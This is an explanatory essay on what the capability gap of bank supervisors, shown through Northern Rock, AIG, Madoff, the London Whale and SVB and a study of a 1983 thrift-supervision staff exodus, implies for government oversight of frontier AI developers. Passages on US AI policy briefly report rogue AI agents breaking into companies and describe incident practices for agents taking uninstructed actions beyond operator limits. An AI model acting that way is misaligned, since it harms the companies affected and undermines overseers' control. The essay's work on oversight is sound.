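# What the capability gap of financial supervisors implies for government oversight of frontier AI developers

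## How bank supervision and frontier AI oversight work

Bank supervision is continuing oversight by government officials who are entitled to a bank's internal information and have discretion to act on what they learn, rather than only enforcing fixed rules. The officials who inspect banks and judge their safety are called examiners. In the United States, examiners work for the states and for three federal agencies: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks. The states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government joined them after the National Banking Act of 1863.

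A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Governments have begun to monitor these companies too, often through AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks but usually cannot block a release. Bank examiners and AI testers both oversee firms that employ more people, pay them better and understand their own products better than the overseer does. The capability gap is the overseer's shortfall in staff, expertise, information or tools. Financial supervisors have faced one for generations, and people who think about AI oversight have started to ask what they learned from it.

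### Beyond the rulebook

Enforcing a rule means checking conduct against a written text. Bank examiners do this when they check whether a US bank holds the required minimum of capital, which is owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the public have to. Examiners can also press a bank to change a practice that breaks no rule, on the ground that it looks unsafe. Most of what they tell banks is not binding, but banks usually comply.

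In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, traces this compliance to the legal threats behind the advice. In the nineteenth century, he writes, the Comptroller of the Currency could urge an imprudent bank to change but could punish it only by closing it, and only if it had also broken the statute. Closing a bank over a modest breach would have cut off credit to its borrowers, so the Comptroller sometimes let even plain violations pass. Congress later supplied milder tools. In 1966 it let the agencies issue cease-and-desist orders against "unsafe or unsound" practices and remove bank officials, and in 1978 it added fines. The agencies also approve mergers and new branches, so a bank that wants to complete a merger quickly has good reason to fix whatever its examiners have complained about.

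Tarullo argues that supervisors would need this discretion even with better rules, because nobody can observe what regulators want to limit, the risk that a bank fails. The Environmental Protection Agency can measure what comes out of a smokestack, but no agency can measure whether a bank is running a 1 percent risk of failure. The rules therefore set limits on measures that track this risk imperfectly, chiefly capital and liquidity (cash, and assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash). The three large US banks that failed in the spring of 2023 appear, with one possible exception, to have complied with the capital and other rules for most of the period that the official reviews covered.

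Outsiders cannot fully judge a bank's risks from its accounts. A balance sheet shows investors what share of a bank's assets consists of commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank vetted those loans or how much value the buildings securing them have since lost. Banks can also take on new risk quickly because money moves easily from one use to another, and most depositors have little reason to investigate because the government insures their deposits. An examiner with access to loan files, risk reports and staff can check what the balance sheet leaves out while there is still time to address any problems.

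Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. Perfectly safe banks could hold only government bonds and make no loans, so supervisors have had to judge how much risk to allow. Tarullo suggests that they should protect the balance between lending and stability already built into the capital rules, and step in where a bank's practices undermine it. Neither Congress nor the agencies have settled on such a standard. Without one, people can blame almost any bank failure at least partly on supervision, which makes supervisors' record hard to assess.

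### One supervisory year at a large bank

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2017) describes what supervisors do but doesn't judge whether it works. Eisenbach, Haughwout and their four co-authors all worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which at the time supervised twelve of the sixteen financial firms that the Federal Reserve considered most important to the financial system. Most of the paper's figures come from 2014.

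Each of the largest firms had its own supervisory team, led by a senior officer who dealt with the firm's chief executive and board. The team also included financial analysts and specialists in the firm's lines of business and in functions such as governance. Teams had between eight and twenty-one members, with an average of twelve. Specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity, added about nine more people per firm. People in the AI debate cite a figure of 15 to 20 Federal Reserve staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banking groups) in 2014, which roughly fits these numbers if the risk specialists are counted.

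Staff normally moved to another firm within five years, partly to keep them from adopting the firm's point of view. That was also one reason the New York Fed was moving its teams out of the firms' buildings. The teams spent about 55 percent of their hours there in 2014, down from roughly 90 percent in the preceding decade.

Each year, the team first assessed the main risks facing the firm. The senior officer used this assessment to write a twelve-month supervision plan, which the firm never saw. A committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve set the final priorities, because there was often more work than staff could do.

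The team then spent much of its time on reading and meetings. It could ask for any report or data the firm produced, and it received daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on performance, risk exposures and internal controls. The volume made a full, detailed review hard, so members read mainly for changes. They paid particular attention to reports that went to the firm's directors and senior managers, because these showed what the decision-makers knew. In meetings they asked questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" and often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers could point to a problem.

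When something looked wrong, or the team did not understand part of the business, it investigated further, sometimes through a formal examination. The examiners sent the bank a letter announcing the subject and requesting information, wrote a memo on what they wanted to find out, tested the bank's practices (sometimes down to individual transactions), presented their findings at a meeting and followed up with a written report. Teams often preferred a less formal version, which was more flexible and quicker to start. Other exercises covered many firms at once. The annual review of capital planning included thirty-three firms in 2016, and a firm whose plan the Federal Reserve rejected faced restrictions on dividends and share buybacks. In 2014, examinations of single firms took up about 25 of the 189 full-time posts that Eisenbach and colleagues break down by activity.

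Suppose an examination finds that a bank's loan officers keep exceeding its limits on property lending. Supervisors will probably issue a "matter requiring attention", a written notice to the bank's board or one of its senior committees that describes the deficiency and sets a deadline for fixing it. If the danger is serious, or if the bank has neglected an earlier criticism, they issue a "matter requiring immediate attention" instead. The bank typically draws up a plan, which the supervisory team reviews, and the team later checks whether the fix will last. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed received about 1,340 of the ordinary notices and 160 of the urgent ones. Repairs were slow, and about 660 of the ordinary notices were still open at the end of the period, with an average age of 1.7 years.

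A bank that does not fix the problem can expect stronger measures. The next step is a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement that typically covers several deficiencies and often restricts the firm while it fixes them. Formal actions, which include written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines, are more severe. They have legal force, and the Federal Reserve publishes most of them. A firm that breaches one may have to limit its growth or sell assets. Supervisors can go straight to formal actions, but the same firms received only about 20 in those four years. The public saw just a handful of orders because almost everything else, including all 1,500 notices, stayed secret.

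The team finally condensed the year's work into a rating, which the committee approved after reviewing all the large firms together. In 2014 the scale ran from 1 (strongest) to 5. The Federal Reserve has since created a separate rating system for large holding companies, but the banks they own still receive a rating from 1 to 5. A poorly rated bank pays more for deposit insurance and needs official approval to change its directors or senior managers, and its owner may be unable to carry out mergers or open new branches.

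All this describes bank supervision at close to full strength. Tarullo notes that the agencies have taken a lighter approach under President Trump's appointees, and he cites an October 2025 press report that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30 percent.

### Who oversees frontier AI developers

No government has assigned a team like that to an AI company. As of late 2026, several bodies do parts of the job, and their rights differ widely.

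The US federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests models for dangerous abilities, and developers cooperate voluntarily. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* recounts that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump then formed a Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work in the field.

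The US government gave the center more tasks in 2026 but did not require developers to cooperate. In August, the White House finished a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that participation is voluntary. A month later, the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

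In October the center and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents, during training or testing, take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. The practices include independent outside checks on a developer's controls and a decision by senior leadership before work resumes. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that developers may ignore the practices and that reporting incidents and near-misses to the center is also voluntary. A bank examiner who found a comparable lapse could demand the records and set a deadline for fixing it.

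The center's own position is insecure. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story of November 2026, cites two anonymous former officials who said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story fear political interference with the center's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more prominence and money. The center also lacked a permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It has still done other work, including the October practices and a test of 600 chemistry questions with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test, which measures how models handle requests that could serve either good or harmful ends.

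The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models before and after release and publishes research on their risks. It has no statutory power to demand access or stop a release, so it depends on agreements with developers.

The European Union's AI Office has a firmer legal basis. Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Of all these bodies, the Office comes closest to a bank examiner's combination of information rights and discretion, though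 it has had its enforcement powers only for months.

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, though Congress has not. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and assigns oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. Both laws compel developers to disclose specified information, which is a narrower power than a bank examiner's power to choose what to examine.

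Third-party evaluators, such as METR in California and Apollo Research in London, are organisations outside both the developer and the government that test models or audit a developer. They generally work by agreement with the developer, which largely decides what they may see.

### How banks came into the AI debate

In 2025, Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposed that governments oversee these companies much as they oversee banks, with broad powers to gather information and discretion in using it. The paper lists the differences in expertise and pay between companies and government among the dangers of this approach. Others have since taken up the idea of a permanent team for each developer, following the Federal Reserve's model.

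In a 2026 paper, Tarullo, one of the most experienced experts on bank supervision, is much less optimistic about the model that the AI debate is borrowing. He thinks that supervision in its present form is prone to periodic, serious failure, even under agency leaders who want it to work, and that AI tools for supervisors may be the best hope of fixing it.

Examiners can fail in two ways. They may miss a danger because they lack the people, knowledge, information or tools to see it, which is the capability gap. Or they may see the danger but be unwilling to use their powers. More staff, deeper access and better tools would help an AI overseer with the first kind of failure but might do nothing for the second. The lessons for AI oversight therefore depend on how much each kind contributed to the problems in bank supervision.

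## What five supervisory failures in finance show about the capability gap

The capability gap consists of shortfalls in four things: staff, expertise, information and tools. Staff is the number of people available for the work. Expertise is what those people understand, including whether they would recognise a danger if they saw it on paper. Information is what they can find out about the firm from its records and employees. Tools are the data systems and models they use to make sense of that information. Fixing one shortfall may do nothing for another. For example, an examiner who doesn't understand derivatives gains little from more documents.

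Willingness to act, the readiness to use one's powers on a problem one has seen, is separate from all four. It also differs from authority, since an official may want to stop a danger but have no legal power to do so. Cases in which supervisors had the evidence in their files and did nothing are hard to classify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether they failed to understand the evidence or wanted to avoid a fight.

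The shortfall of supervisory staff in American banking is easy to measure. Tarullo puts the combined assets of the five largest US bank holding companies at about $2.3 trillion in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than a threefold rise after inflation. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022, from 2,448 to roughly 3,700. Mergers save supervisors some work, because one bank with $10 billion in assets takes fewer hours to examine than five with $2 billion each, but Tarullo thinks the growth of the banks far outweighs this. He worries more about expertise. Checking loan files takes different skills from judging whether a bank has used derivatives sensibly to protect itself against interest rate changes, and he thinks it very unlikely that the average supervisor assigned to a large bank can detect the hidden risks that the rules fail to contain.

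None of this proves that the gap causes failures. The best evidence on whether it does comes from official inquiries into particular cases, which sometimes record what the supervisors knew and when.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock became Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender within a decade. According to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, it financed this growth with short-term borrowing from other banks rather than customers' deposits. In August 2007 that lending dried up. The Bank of England had to give it emergency loans, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised the bank the following February.

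The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks, asked its internal auditors to review its work on Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. The auditors listed four failings. According to 4NI's *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (2008), the supervisory team had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough on how changing markets threatened their business model, and the FSA's own managers had not properly checked the team's work. Too few people worked on the bank, and the FSA had not made full use of the risk information it already held. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that key meetings went unrecorded and that senior FSA managers were not engaged enough.

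The FSA had few staff supervising Northern Rock at least partly because it had judged the bank to be safe and assigned people elsewhere. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, about eighteen months before the rescue an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock should have the lightest supervisory regime, and had lengthened the interval between major risk reviews from two years to three.

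The agency's general outlook probably mattered too. In *The FSA's Supervisory Enhancement Programme*, its response to the audit, the Financial Services Authority accepted that its supervision had lacked the intensity and rigour to challenge the bank's board on risk. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves To Enhance Supervision In Wake Of Northern* reports that even after the audit, the agency's own board reaffirmed an approach based on broad principles, under which a firm's directors and managers carry the primary responsibility.

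Britain was also badly prepared to deal with a failing bank. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had known since 2004 of gaps in their ability to do so. They did some work on the problem but, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, did not treat it as a priority.

### AIG

The insurer AIG owned a savings bank, so the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised the whole group. The OTS, which Congress has since abolished, was a small federal agency for savings institutions. The danger came from another subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. The seller of a swap collects regular fees and promises to cover the buyer's loss if a particular debt goes bad. Many of AIG's contracts also required it to hand over collateral if the debts lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself.

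The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that AIG had sold swaps on about $79 billion of mostly mortgage-related securities. AIG had not put up collateral at the start, set aside capital against the swaps or hedged them. When the buyers demanded collateral in 2008, AIG could not pay, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to its rescue.

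The OTS had the right to examine the group and knew that AIG sold swaps, which OTS officials regarded as low-risk. John Reich, a former director of the agency, told the commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's liability on the swaps was. Another senior official said that the agency's power over the parent company existed to protect the insured savings bank, not to protect AIG from a subsidiary like Financial Products.

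The OTS mainly lacked expertise. Its staff knew savings banks, but AIG's fate depended on complex derivatives. The agency's narrow view of its job made this worse, because officials who think a subsidiary is outside their concern have little reason to learn how it works. Deeper access would have made little difference while the agency held that view.

### Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money and reporting steady profits from trades he never made. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had several chances to catch him. Its inspector general counted six substantive complaints between June 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The agency also knew of two 2001 articles that questioned his unusually consistent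 returns.

Some of the complaints were very precise. The SEC received versions of one in 2000, 2001 and 2005, the last of which listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". In 2004, SEC examiners came across emails from another firm whose employees had looked into their own investment with Madoff. One email explained why he couldn't be trading options as he described, because the options exchanges did not handle enough volume and it was inconceivable that he had found anyone to take the other side of such large trades privately.

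The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's advisory business. Consultants working for Kotz said that the most critical step in checking for a Ponzi scheme is to confirm the trades with an independent party. SEC staff never did so, though they repeatedly came close:

- In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of US securities holdings, but got them from Madoff instead of from the company.
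- In one of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, they drafted a request for trading data to the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry regulator, but never sent it because they thought that reviewing the data would take too long.
- In the other, an assistant director wrote to the institution through which Madoff claimed to settle his trades. It replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. The assistant director did nothing further, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.
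- In the investigation that followed the 2005 complaint, enforcement staff learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, and took it no further.

Madoff had given examiners his account number at the depository, and Talking Points Memo reports that he told Kotz he then expected to be caught. Different offices ran the 2004 and 2005 examinations, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it.

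Kotz found no evidence that money, personal ties or pressure from senior officials had influenced the work, even though one SEC official had a relationship with Madoff's niece and later married her. He described the teams as relatively inexperienced and poorly prepared. The examiners focused on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his clients' orders, and the enforcement staff focused on whether he should register as an investment adviser. Many team members did not know enough about trading practices and simply accepted Madoff's explanations, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*.

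A lack of expertise explains most of this, though perhaps not all. Examiners didn't need to understand options to send a letter that was already written, or to question why a busy trader's account showed no trades. The SEC had enough information and the power to get more. Private firms without that power saw the same warning signs and decided not to invest. The examinations also did harm, because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors. An overseer that checks badly can therefore leave the public worse off than one that openly doesn't check.

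### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Traders in London had built up the positions for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Other traders called one of them the London Whale because his trades were so large. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised the bank, had about 65 examiners on site, so a lack of staff is unlikely to explain the supervisory failure.

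*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the bank had told the OCC very little about the portfolio and had left important data on the Chief Investment Office's performance out of its routine reports. In January 2012 the bank told examiners that it planned to shrink the portfolio. Instead, the portfolio roughly tripled over the next few months, from $51 billion to $157 billion in net face value.

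But the bank did give the OCC some of the relevant information. The trades broke internal risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the bank's regular reports to the OCC recorded breaches. In January the bank also introduced a new model for value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but the worst days. The new model cut the portfolio's measured risk by about half, although the positions had become no safer. The bank told the OCC about the change, and the OCC did not question it. In 2010, examiners had criticised the same office for failing to document its investment decisions properly. The head of the office objected strongly, and the OCC did not follow up on the criticism.

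This is the only one of the five cases in which the firm's withholding of information explains much of the failure. Even here, the examiners could have demanded the missing reports. The subcommittee blamed the OCC for accepting incomplete reports and failing to investigate the breaches. A legal right to information helps only if someone notices what is missing and insists on getting it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

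Official reviewers found evidence for two incompatible accounts of how Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was supervised. Senator Jon Tester, a Democrat, said that regulators "knew the problem but nobody dropped the hammer", while Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, said that they had been "asleep at the wheel" (The Washington Times, 2023).

SVB served start-ups and technology companies, and it quadrupled in size within a few years. At the end of 2022, 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 percent across the industry. Uninsured depositors have good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It had also removed its hedges against rising rates, and it had no chief risk officer for most of its final year.

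Under the accounting rules for a bank of SVB's size, losses on these bonds did not reduce its regulatory capital until it sold them, so its capital looked ample. It reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022. Tarullo notes that this figure would have been about minus $3 billion if the bonds had been valued at market prices. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after that, and regulators closed it.

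SVB's supervisors had most of the relevant facts but misjudged how serious they were. Tarullo examined the reviews and the supervisory papers that the Federal Reserve released, and found that the supervisors had looked almost exclusively at how SVB managed its liquidity risk and hardly at how much liquidity it had. Nothing in the papers shows that they understood how badly rising rates could hurt the bank, even after the Federal Reserve had begun a series of four increases of 0.75 percentage points in 2022. They were apparently reassured that the US government backed most of the bonds, which protected SVB against default but not against a fall in the bonds' price. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also noted a lack of expertise in the team that had overseen SVB when it was smaller but growing fast.

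Supervisors did spot other problems but were slow to act on them. Examinations had found various weaknesses, yet supervisors did not downgrade the bank's overall rating until August 2022, according to the ABA Banking Journal's (2023) report on the inspector general's review. In July 2022, SVB failed its own liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank could meet withdrawals in a bad month. Supervisors took no action, and may have accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was only "operational".

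SVB kept failing the test. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, the managers arranged some extra funding, slowly and incompletely, and also switched to less cautious assumptions, which masked part of the risk. They had also changed the assumptions in the interest rate risk model when it gave bad results. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning, yet the supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. A new model had likewise lowered JPMorgan's measured risk in 2012. Even an examiner who could not build such a model could ask why the bank changed it just when the results turned bad.

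The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated SVB's vulnerabilities and had not done enough about those they did identify. SVB's supervision therefore suffered from a shortage of both expertise and willingness to act. The reviews do not establish who was unwilling. The examiners who dealt with the bank may have been too patient, or their superiors may have been too slow and demanding when they reviewed proposals for tougher measures.

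Signature Bank of New York failed the same weekend, and its case for a capability gap is simpler. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervised the bank, attributed its own poor performance largely to trouble filling posts on its supervisory team and the team's lack of suitable experience.

### The pattern across the cases

| Case | What supervisors had | What they missed | What they saw and left alone | Main explanation |
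|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock, 2007 | Knowledge of the funding model; risk information they did not fully use | How exposed the bank was if other banks stopped lending | Changing market conditions, on which they did not press managers | Staff, partly by the FSA's own choice; weak challenge |
| AIG, 2008 | The right to examine the whole group | The size of the liability on the swaps | Swap sales, which they thought low-risk | Expertise; a narrow view of the agency's job |
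| Madoff, 2008 | Six complaints; evidence that trades were missing | That he was not trading | Contradictory and implausible answers | Expertise |
| London Whale, 2012 | Reports of limit breaches; notice of the new risk model | The portfolio's size and danger | Incomplete reports; an earlier criticism of the same office | Information withheld by the bank; failure to pursue it |
| SVB, 2023 | Figures on deposits and bonds; failed stress tests | How badly rising rates could hurt the bank | Weak liquidity management; softened model assumptions | Expertise; willingness to act |

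Expertise comes up more often than any other part of the gap. Staff numbers matter most at Northern Rock, where the supervisor had decided the bank needed little attention. None of the inquiries put the main blame on tools, although Kotz was considering recommending that SEC examiners get direct access to certain trading databases.

All five supervisors had wider rights to information than most AI safety institutes have, and most of them failed even though they already had the important evidence or could easily have obtained it. Access matters, because staff can't interpret documents they never receive. But an AI institute with a bank examiner's access could still fail as the SEC did with Madoff if its staff didn't know what to look for.

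Sorting the cases this way takes some judgement, because the inquiries describe what officials did much better than they explain why. Another reader might blame the SEC's unsent letter on a lack of will, or the OCC's silence about JPMorgan's new model on examiners who did not understand it.

### Why examiners keep to the list

Tarullo accepts that examiners sometimes hope for jobs at the banks or gradually come to think like bankers, but he doubts that these familiar explanations for timid supervision account for recurring failures. He points out that a bank looking for good staff has reason to prefer a rigorous examiner to a pliant one.

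Tarullo takes more seriously the economist Edward Kane's argument about the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many American mortgage lenders became insolvent. Kane thought that supervisors put off closing these lenders because closures would make the supervisors look incompetent and hurt their chances of a well-paid job after government. Tarullo finds this less persuasive for a bank that is not yet close to insolvency. Since 1991, inspectors general have had to investigate every bank failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, and they usually assign some blame to the supervisors. Fear for their reputations should therefore make examiners stricter.

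Tarullo looks instead at how examiners get ahead within their own agency. Suppose its conscientious leaders notice a risk growing across the industry, for example in a new type of loan, and make it a priority for every team. They are in effect adding it to a checklist of earlier priorities. Because the leaders can't watch the examiners' daily work, managers check whether each team has covered each item.

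Suppose an examiner notices something odd at her bank that isn't on the list. Investigating it takes time away from the listed items, and if one of those goes wrong, she will get the blame. If she proposes formal action on the unlisted problem, her superiors may reject it. That would weaken her position among her colleagues, and with the bank too if it found out, since a bank can more safely ignore an examiner whose agency doesn't back her. If she leaves the problem alone and it later ruins the bank, she can at least say that she did what the agency asked.

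In what he calls a "decidedly unscientific" exercise, Tarullo has asked many supervisors over the years why the prospect of blame after a failure does not outweigh all this. They generally answered that any given bank will probably not fail, while departing from the leaders' priorities has immediate downsides.

The checklist can also make examiners too strict about small things. To show that they are covering a priority, they may issue formal notices about minor defects, or insist that a bank adopt a supposed best practice when its own method works just as well. So bankers who complain about pointless demands may be right, even while the same examiners overlook a serious danger.

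Outsiders tend to correct examiners for being too harsh, but not for being too lenient. A bank can complain about harsh examiners to their superiors or to a friendly member of Congress. Almost nobody can tell when examiners are too lenient, and in good times few people would care. When the banking agencies proposed guidance on commercial property lending in 2006, members of both parties objected that it would harm economic growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after heavy losses on such loans.

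Cautious examiners are already inclined to hold back, which makes it easier for leaders to lighten supervision. Leaders can demand more proof before they approve formal action, and the public is unlikely to notice. Tarullo reads the inspector general's report as suggesting that this happened at SVB. That possibility makes SVB a poor test of his theory. Examiners might have failed to follow up because internal incentives discouraged them or because leaders had signalled restraint, and he acknowledges that the record fits either explanation.

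His account is best read as an informed insider's hypothesis. If it is right, the capability gap is harder to distinguish from unwillingness to act. Examiners who spend their time working through a list miss dangers that are not on it, and afterwards they seem to have lacked expertise. Hiring more examiners might mostly produce longer lists, so an agency would also have to change what it rewards or find another way to direct attention to unlisted problems. One attraction of Tarullo's proposal that supervisors use AI is that it might offer such a way.

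### What failures leave out

Because supervision is confidential, the public usually learns about it only after something has gone wrong. Inspectors general have mostly reviewed the failures of small banks, since governments tend to rescue large ones. The 2023 reviews were essentially the first look at how supervisors had handled larger American banks. Nobody knows how many banks survived because an examiner stepped in early. Five notorious failures therefore can't show how often supervisors fail, or how often a lack of expertise is the reason.

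Reviewers also have the benefit of hindsight, and a decision that was difficult but reasonable at the time looks foolish once the bank has collapsed. Poor supervision also does not always determine the outcome. Langton (2008) reported in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, called the regulator's work on Northern Rock unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome.

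Some inquiries were much more thorough than others. For the Madoff report, Kotz's office searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. The reviews of the 2023 bank failures contain very little about what supervisors said to one another, so it is often unclear whether someone raised the right concern and a colleague or superior overruled it. The Federal Reserve also left some of its supervisory work out of its review of SVB, including substantial work on the bank's information technology. The omitted work matters for judging whether the examiners spent their time on the wrong subjects.

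Agencies that investigate themselves may also prefer some explanations to others. In *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, the finance professor Jayanth Varma suspected that the FSA had published a "somewhat sanitized" summary of its Northern Rock audit. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* says the Federal Reserve was frank about its supervisors' mistakes but blamed a 2018 loosening of the rules for mid-sized banks rather than inflation and its own interest rate increases.

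Tarullo makes several of these points himself and still thinks the record is bad. Three of the country's 30 largest banks failed within about two months in 2023, and he takes this as a sign that supervision cannot be relied on to catch serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the rules. But he also thinks the statistical research, which covers sound banks as well as failed ones, shows that supervision on the whole makes the banking system safer.

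## Whether more supervisory staff and attention make banks safer

If the capability gap matters, banks should take more risk when supervisors are scarce and less when supervisors watch them closely. Economists can test this by comparing large numbers of banks, including those that never failed, whereas inquiries into famous failures can't.

Supervisors spend more time on troubled banks. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, found that the Federal Reserve spent more than three times as many hours on banks with the two worst ratings as on banks with the best. Simply comparing hours with outcomes can therefore make supervision look harmful even if it helps. To avoid this problem, researchers look for cases in which supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the condition of the banks.

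### When almost all the supervisors quit

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly lent to home buyers. The one in Little Rock covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In September 1983 it moved to Dallas, a few months after the federal board in Washington approved the move. The official reason was Dallas's better transport links.

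The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Most of those who stayed were clerical staff. Two field supervisors were left to divide a territory of 550,000 square miles with almost 500 thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) used this accidental loss of staff to estimate how much risk-taking supervision had been preventing, in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*.

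Thrift oversight had an unusual division of labour. Examiners employed by the board in Washington checked the books for breaches of the rules, while regional supervisors judged the quality of loans and managers and pressed boards of directors to fix problems. The district therefore lost mainly the people who exercised judgement. The number of examinations also fell by 28 percent, and many of the rest lasted only part of a day. Scrutiny took about two years to return to normal.

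Kandrac and Schlusche used a method called difference-in-differences. They studied only federally chartered thrifts, which all followed nearly identical rules, and recorded what share of each thrift's assets consisted of risky property investments, chiefly loans for commercial buildings, land development and construction. Congress had only recently let thrifts expand into this business, and few of their managers knew it well. The calculation then had three steps:

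1. They measured how much the risky share changed in the Little Rock district after the move. This alone proves little, because something else might have pushed thrifts everywhere towards riskier loans.
2. They measured the change over the same period in the rest of the country, where supervision continued as before. This serves as an estimate of what would have happened in the district anyway.
3. They subtracted the national change from the district's change, and attributed what was left to the loss of supervision.

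If the risky share rose from 10 to 16 percent in the district and from 8 to 9 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be five percentage points, the district's six-point rise minus the one-point rise elsewhere. The district's higher starting point doesn't matter because the method compares changes. But the estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had the office stayed put. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups did move in parallel before the office moved, which is the best available check.

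The actual estimate was about five percentage points without further adjustment, and about 3.5 points after adjusting for local economic conditions and each thrift's finances. Both figures are averages over the whole period after the move, but the effect grew with time and exceeded seven points by the end of 1985. The thrifts had little to absorb losses on these loans, since their net worth, as regulators measured it, averaged about 3.5 percent of assets by the middle of the decade.

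Thrifts in the district also grew 15 to 21 percent more than thrifts elsewhere. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but the increase came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which the rules let them count as capital. Without those items, their capital fell by about one percent of assets relative to other thrifts. Minimum capital rules applied throughout, and the thrifts met them partly with capital that could not absorb losses.

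Texas had a property boom in these years and oil prices were falling, so local conditions might explain the results. In slides discussing the study, Manela (2018) notes the general difficulty that a bad economy can raise risk and reduce supervision at the same time. Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district and also produced little oil, and found the same pattern. Leaving out Texas barely changed the results. They also repeated the analysis on similar commercial banks, which operated in the same local economies under different supervisors, and found no effect.

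Further evidence comes from the reversal in early 1986, when the other eleven districts lent the district 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week operation. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous year's level, and the gap in risky lending between the district and the rest of the country stopped widening. The visitors could restrain the thrifts they inspected without any prior knowledge of them.

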